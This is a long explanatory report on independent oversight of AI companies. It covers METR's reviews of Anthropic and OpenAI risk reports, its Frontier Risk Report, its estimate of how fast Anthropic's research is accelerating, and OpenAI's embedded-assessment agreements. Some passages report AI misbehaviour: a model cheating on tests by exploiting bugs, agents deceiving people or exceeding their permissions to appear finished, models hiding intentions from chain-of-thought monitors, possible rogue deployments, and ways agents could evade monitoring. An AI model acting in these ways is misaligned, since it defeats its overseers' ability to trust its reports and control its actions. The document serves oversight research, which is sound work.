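Follow-up questions worked better. Before answering, models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, which a company can monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave such signs out. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake appears to have been honest, but METR would have relied on the first answer if it had stopped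 at the checklist.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the company was overconfident about how well its tests would reveal bad intentions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company responded that it largely agreed with the reviews. By then Anthropic had fixed many of the problems METR had raised. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant, while the published one listed 12, 3 of them significant. The fixes probably improved Anthropic's report, but readers could not see how good it had been before METR intervened.

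In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it originally received and one of the version it expected Anthropic to publish, and recommended that readers start with the first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an assessor would not have before a model's release.

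METR's May 2026 review was more critical. It examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research and development, which drew on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Besides the survey's other weaknesses, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. With 16 people, each answer accounts for about six percentage points, and such a mistake is hard to notice without the individual answers. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

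METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because of its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the conclusion does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

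### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol results

METR has tested OpenAI's models more often than it has reviewed the company's arguments. In June 2026 it published a post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had received access to the model and its raw chain of thought, and answers to questions about how OpenAI had trained and monitored it. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert.

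The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test software, and METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

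The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on OpenAI's own results from other tests, which the company had shared.

METR also looked at incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside OpenAI. It found these fairly reassuring, since a company that detects and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably detect more serious cases too. But it warned that a later model might appear to behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection, and that an assessor could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

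Under the nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, though such an understanding is of little use to an assessor if the company changes its mind over an embarrassing result. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It had reported the same understanding and outcome when Anthropic reviewed its text in 2025. METR defends such reviews as a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it told readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight.

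### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol post, and under better terms. The report assesses the risks from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, inside the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. A review of a single model can become outdated when the company builds a stronger one, as happened with Opus 4.6. METR therefore assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole and designed the assessment to be repeatable at regular intervals.

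METR first negotiated a separate agreement with each company. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also filled in a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

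METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It told them the draft was for notice, not approval, and made only minor edits after reading their comments.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR supplemented what the companies told it with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It also studied incidents that companies had reported publicly or to METR in private. Separately, one of its researchers spent several weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's agents. An Anthropic employee initiated that work, and METR did no equivalent work at the other three companies.

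METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but that they lacked the means to keep a large one hidden from an active investigation, or to keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

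The evidence on the agents' motives was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, either to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious outside artificial tests to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

Other researchers can check some of this evidence by running several of the tests on public models. But METR's view that monitoring would probably work also depended partly on what the companies told it about how they had built and trained their models, which is harder to check. For instance, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had corrected itself on a similar question a few months earlier, so such a statement deserves some caution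 even from a company that means to be truthful.

### Silent exit, redactions and missing comparisons

METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before it had approved any non-public information for the report. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. Readers therefore can't tell from the public report on four companies whether a fifth started and withdrew.

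Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and the assessor finds serious problems at four. If two of those four leave, the public report will show serious problems at two of eight companies, or 25% instead of 40%, even though everything in it is true. There are only a few leading AI developers, so readers would notice if one were missing, but they could not tell whether it had withdrawn or never joined. By contrast, the public knew that the German bank Helaba had pulled out of the 2011 stress test.

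The right to leave can influence a report even if nobody uses it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. A commenter on METR's summary thought this was the most important part of the report, because "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

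Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. This affects readers more than METR, which had seen the redacted material. For example, if METR had ten reassuring and ten worrying details about a company, and the company removed six of the worrying ones, METR's conclusion would still reflect all 20, but a reader checking it would see ten reassuring details and only four worrying ones.

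METR says it chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Most careful authors would do the same. These omissions would bias the report in the companies' favour only if METR had held favourable claims to a lower standard, which readers cannot check.

The report also avoids inviting comparisons between companies, whereas the Federal Reserve publishes stress test results for each named bank. Without comparisons, a company with poor safeguards can receive the same general verdict as more careful rivals, and customers and investors have less reason to pressure it. But some companies might have refused to take part if they had expected a ranking.

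METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits, which it describes in the report's summary. It says that the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had, and that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This defence is fairly convincing for the main finding, because no company would have chosen to announce that its agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and METR published that without asking permission. The defence is weaker for what the report leaves out, because a reader who finds no criticism of a particular company cannot conclude that METR had none. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

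### How METR protects the companies' information

Companies are unlikely to give METR their most sensitive records if they expect leaks. METR has six confidentiality levels, which cover both those records and information about its relationships with companies. It labels documents and chat channels with their level so that staff don't have to remember it. It also blocks people from sharing a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. At the strictest level, METR keeps secret even the name of the company whose model it is testing. Researchers use the model's codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

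Many of the rules concern everyday ways of revealing a secret by accident. A meeting title can reveal one if it appears on the screen outside a conference room, and staff who say which models METR does not have may give away which ones it does. The policy also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

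Staff must also base any comments on AI companies solely on public information. This protects the companies' secrets, but it prevents the outsiders who know most about a company from using that knowledge to correct its misleading statements, unless the company has approved the relevant facts for publication.

METR keeps its own access logs, so a company cannot use them to see what METR's assessors are looking into. Outside security experts advise METR. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor examined whether its controls were suitably designed on a particular date. The more demanding Type II also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

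The attempted break-in of May 2026 shows why that difference matters. METR had accidentally put sensitive data about AI models into a database meant only for less sensitive material, and a fault in a public website made the database accessible in principle. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault, and METR paid a reward. The rules for separating the data were sound, but one mistake in applying them put the data at risk. METR has since moved its public services onto separate infrastructure and hired a head of security.

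### The five questions applied to METR

| Question | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Anthropic shared its reports with METR; donors fund METR | OpenAI gave METR access; donors fund METR | METR designed the pilot and the companies chose to join; donors fund METR |
| Can anyone compel access? | No | No | No, and a company could leave silently |
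| How does the assessor check completeness? | Follow-up questions; in 2025, also a checklist and one staff interview | OpenAI's answers, plus METR's own tests | A questionnaire, METR's own tests, and work inside one of the four companies |
| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | An internal Anthropic team also reviewed the 2025 report; outsiders could not | Others can test the released model, but lack the non-public material | Others lack the internal models and the companies' answers |
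| Who decides what to publish? | METR in 2025, after Anthropic's confidentiality review | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR, but each company controlled the non-public facts about itself |

METR's terms with the companies did not improve steadily. METR published the Frontier Risk Report without company approval, but a month later it published the GPT-5.6 Sol post with OpenAI's approval. That October, Anthropic still had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although METR did its other work there that autumn under newer terms. Each contract covered one piece of work, so a right that METR won in one negotiation did not carry over to the next.

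METR also had no outside counterpart that had seen the same material from all four companies, so nobody could challenge its judgement as the York and Oregon teams could challenge each other's. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She also expects AI companies to learn from one another this way, since they find it difficult to share safety methods with competitors in private. In the Frontier Risk Report, however, METR could publish a company's non-public facts only with that company's permission.

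## METR's assessment inside Anthropic and what was redacted

METR's four-company report covered many kinds of risk in a single month. In August 2026, METR began a narrower study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and it published the results on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

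The speed of research matters to outside assessors because a company whose models help build their successors may produce each generation sooner than the last, leaving less time to examine each one. It also matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must reach, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

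### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's time, whereas the three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in had six days. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, employees' use of AI and the computing power used to train each model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

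METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, Brinsa reports, so it had to rely on scores that Anthropic had produced. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, though METR got more than it had expected. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, Bot Mutiny notes. A bank could not have ended one of the Fed's inquiries this way. However, METR had not reached a conclusion on that point, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a particular result.

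One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. Few people can interpret the training records of a leading AI company, and the companies want to hire them, so the same conflict will probably come up again.

In mid-October, when the study was nearly finished, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. They received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

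METR alone decided the methods and conclusions of the acceleration study, but Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could publish a summary of the redactions, a right it links to the approach to risk assessment it published on 14 October.

METR had less control over a smaller job it did for Anthropic during the same weeks. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, and one interview. METR also ran a few tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

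### One scale for many benchmarks

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmark results into one score, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

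1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the scores at once, and the abilities, after rescaling, become the index.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks make ability estimates less reliable. Raising a score from 50% to 51% takes an increase of about 0.04 in s × A, while raising it from 97% to 98% takes about 0.42, ten times as much. One ambiguous question can therefore shift a model's estimated ability considerably when its score is near 100%. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right.

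Because METR had internal records, it could include models that Anthropic never released and date each model by the day most employees gained access to it. Public release dates can mislead when a company holds one model back longer than usual. If the index is rising by 29 points a year, an extra delay of three months will make that model look about seven points worse than the trend.

### An estimate of 1.9 and its range

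In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic was therefore making about two years of its earlier progress per year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous reader dprkay (2026) discusses METR's chart using a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

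The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, as Brinsa points out, the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on assumptions inside the index. When METR varied the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

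METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would give less reason to doubt its figure.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded. METR said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. This judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, yet its range is almost as wide as the one METR got by changing the assumptions behind the index. The redacted evidence seems to have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real, but not much more certain of its size.

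### A single jump or a lasting change

A company's scores can also rise quickly because of one unusually good model. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and a new kind of model adds another 10 points at once. After six months the score is 17.5 points higher, a pace of 35 points a year. Later models will go back to improving at 15 points a year if nothing else has changed, but will keep improving faster than that if research has become permanently faster. Only scores from models built after the jump can distinguish the two cases.

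Mowshowitz thinks that someone with only the public scores could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace, but that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. He puts the estimate at about 1.7 before METR added the recent internal models and 1.9 afterwards. That difference is small compared with the confidence interval. The confidential data was more useful for showing that scores had kept climbing.

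The published chart let an outsider, dprkay, examine a third possibility, that progress both jumped at Mythos and climbed faster afterwards. dprkay had Claude redraw the chart this way, and it fitted the points quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster climb began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The fits are informal and rest on a few noisy points, but anyone who disagrees can redo them.

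### How much of the change came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if progress was running at twice the old rate, it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the 80% figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

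Some of the interview evidence is public. Brinsa reports that one researcher said coding a new idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tried far more. Another named hiring as probably the largest factor. Researchers described early signs that AI might soon contribute to the most important parts of model training without supervision, though METR found that it could not yet do so to a highly significant degree.

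In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff can see how colleagues have voted in such a poll, and a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for it to run.

Cotra checked whether a twelvefold speedup for individuals could be consistent with a twofold speedup for the company. She treats progress as growth from two sources, more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to supply all of the extra growth. If compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, doubling the total to four units would require three units from methods, three times as many as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they would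 have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding better methods. In her simple economic formula, labour must then increase by the square of the speedup in methods, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the figure to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

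That is close to 12, but the agreement depends on the exponent assumed for labour. In the same formula, a 2.5-fold speedup in methods would require only 3.7 times the labour if the exponent were 0.7, which gives labour more weight than experiments, and about 21 times if it were 0.3. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, and she calls her own figure very uncertain.

| Finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
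|---|---|---|
| The index rose 1.9 times as fast | The fit to the points on METR's chart, and the abilities of released models | Scores and dates of unreleased models |
| Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions | A rough version, using public benchmark results | Anthropic's internal results |
| 1.4 times for all developers | Much of it, by testing released models | Anthropic's own scores |
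| Training compute did not cause the acceleration | Very little | Anthropic's compute figures and METR's reading of them |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of it | A few quotations from staff | METR's judgement and most of its reasons |

### What Anthropic removed

METR opens its report with a redaction summary and later gives a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's report also omits figures for the acceleration at each stage of model training and for AI's share of it.

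Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less computing power a company needs for the same result when its methods improve. With these, readers could have judged whether better methods explained the rise in the index, and the details of bottlenecks would have helped them judge whether the rise can continue. Mowshowitz reports METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration, but nobody outside can examine the analysis. Readers could have checked the forecasts once Anthropic had built the model they concerned.

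One redaction makes the 80% estimate especially hard to judge. METR quotes an Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation for the data was a "[redacted non-AI factor]". Without knowing the factor, readers cannot judge whether METR was right to give it less weight.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, defended them publicly, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

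Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Competitors could use an account of which methods sped up its research, and if fast progress is dangerous, helping them match it would add to the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Neither motive is a reason to keep the evidence from a second assessor bound by the same confidentiality terms.

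A second assessor could have been useful. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty. Two teams with Anthropic's records might disagree about the 80%, as the York and Oregon teams did about Medtronic's protein, and readers would learn from the size of the disagreement.

METR secured better disclosure of redactions here than in its four-company report, where some redactions were not noted. METR says it describes every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

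Hiding the names of models gave limited protection. The chart shows unreleased models under labels such as "Model 2". dprkay noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. He or she guessed that they were versions of the same underlying models. The guess may be wrong, but a company that expects readers to try to identify hidden models will have a reason to redact dates and scores too.

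### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the unpublished version, which had put the speedup just below two. Journalists had only the public version, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products, but that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research.

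Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two", which was accurate by only 0.03. If the indicator's standard error was 0.33, about what METR's confidence interval for the index would imply, there would be a 46% chance that the true speedup was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but readers could not tell from the public wording that the estimate was so close to two.

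METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on the same day as the acceleration assessment, almost four months after 15 July.

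By then, Anthropic had changed its wording. In the filing for its planned share offering, made public in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already met it. One reason for caution is that the policy compares current progress with the fastest rate Anthropic had previously sustained, and METR warns that its comparison period may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period had been 10% faster than that one, METR's estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.8, below the threshold.

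The comparison of the two risk reports is perhaps the clearest public benefit of METR's confidential access. METR needed only permission to read both versions and report how they differed, without any advanced statistics.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers if it became public.

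Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He noted that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called the findings serious. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

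The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Anthropic might also worry about how securely the committee would store the report or whether it would later publish it. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. METR, by contrast, had spent years building controls against leaks and had agreed in advance to Anthropic's redaction rights.

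A committee might also gain less from the report than Byrne expects. METR's specialists spent eleven weeks with the underlying records and the people who could explain them, and still found much of the evidence ambiguous. Members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to question METR's conclusions, but they could more easily check whether the redacted passages looked like trade secrets or merely embarrassed the company.

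Byrne's letter does not invoke any power to compel disclosure. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but they can do little to enforce this against a company based abroad. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic.

### The five questions applied to METR's work at Anthropic

| Question | Acceleration assessment | Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
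|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Anthropic agreed to admit METR; donors fund METR; Anthropic supplied free tokens | Anthropic and METR made an unpaid agreement |
| Can anyone compel access? | No; Anthropic could decline requests and dropped one planned check | No |
| How does the assessor check completeness? | By comparing several kinds of records, the two versions of the risk report and staff interviews | Mostly through Anthropic's answers, with a few tests by METR |
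| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Outsiders can refit the published index, but lack the redacted evidence | Only with access to the model and to Anthropic's benchmark results |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR wrote the report; Anthropic could redact it; METR could reveal that it had | Anthropic could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

The third answer is the least certain for the acceleration assessment. METR could look for contradictions between benchmark scores, training records and what staff said, which makes it harder to hide something. But METR did not re-run the tests on the unreleased models, so a mistake in Anthropic's own scoring could have passed into the index.

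Even a small error in Anthropic's scores would matter. If its latest score were three points too high, the year's rise would be 26 points instead of 29, and the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. Anthropic had incentives in both directions, because fast progress appeals to investors and the company was preparing to sell shares, but a higher figure also brought it closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

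EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR could have asked to run a few of Anthropic's benchmarks on the unreleased models and compare the results with the company's scores. This would have checked the scoring without requiring Anthropic to publish anything more.

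## OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors and the right to publish

In autumn 2026, AI companies and outside assessors began negotiating terms for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with some of the access its staff have. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that November. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in enough detail to infer which kinds of findings are likely to reach the public.

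### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By then the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

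Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

An open letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon followed these promises. It listed conditions for the companies to meet when bringing in evaluators, and its supporters wanted full access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

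*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. The second check requires access to internal records, because testing the model cannot show whether staff followed a rule. The principles also give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and let companies request redactions.

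### What Reuters learned about the negotiations

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give up some control, but on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that they had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take what they learned to a rival. The two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

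Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's redactions to METR's acceleration study are an example. A contract that lets the company remove any trade secret may therefore let it remove the most important evidence.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. Anthropic reviews a new firm's reports and must approve them until the firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports.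 It told Reuters that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators may disclose any substantial cuts.

OpenAI's position had changed since the previous year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors who tested models before release. The assessors had to submit publications for written approval, and OpenAI reviewed them for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Reviewing for accuracy gives a company more influence than reviewing for confidentiality, because the company and the assessor may disagree about what is accurate.

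The 2025 excerpts also classified the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor bound by that clause would have needed permission to tell readers how the contract limited its report. Cochrane's reviewers rejected a similar condition from Roche in 2009.

### The four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The work concerns alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards for models during training and internal use.

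| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Extent | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training and evaluation data, monitoring records, some staff | Six people for four months | The public, through two reports |
| Goodfire | Signs of unwanted behaviour in a model's internal computations | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
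| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | First phase limited to that run | OpenAI and the public |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

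METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline to repeat an earlier test of the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. In October, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid that monitoring and found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. This access has already led OpenAI to start monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

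Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests more than the models themselves. It will read transcripts of past evaluations and judge whether the tests could have caught what they were meant to catch. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more records during the six weeks, and that OpenAI will decide whether to provide them. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Such a list would have been useful in the academic studies of Facebook, whose readers could not see which data Meta had refused to provide.

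Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz also thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not expect it to serve as an independent check.

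The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) that assessors who handle sensitive material must use OpenAI's devices in its offices. This makes leaks less likely and lets OpenAI provide records it would not send to another organisation. It also puts the assessors' working files on equipment OpenAI controls.

### Apollo's publication terms, clause by clause

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms.

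Apollo will state its methods, conclusions and limitations in each report, including any questions it could not assess. If Apollo planned to examine four claims but had enough evidence for only two, a report on those two might otherwise look complete and fairly clean.

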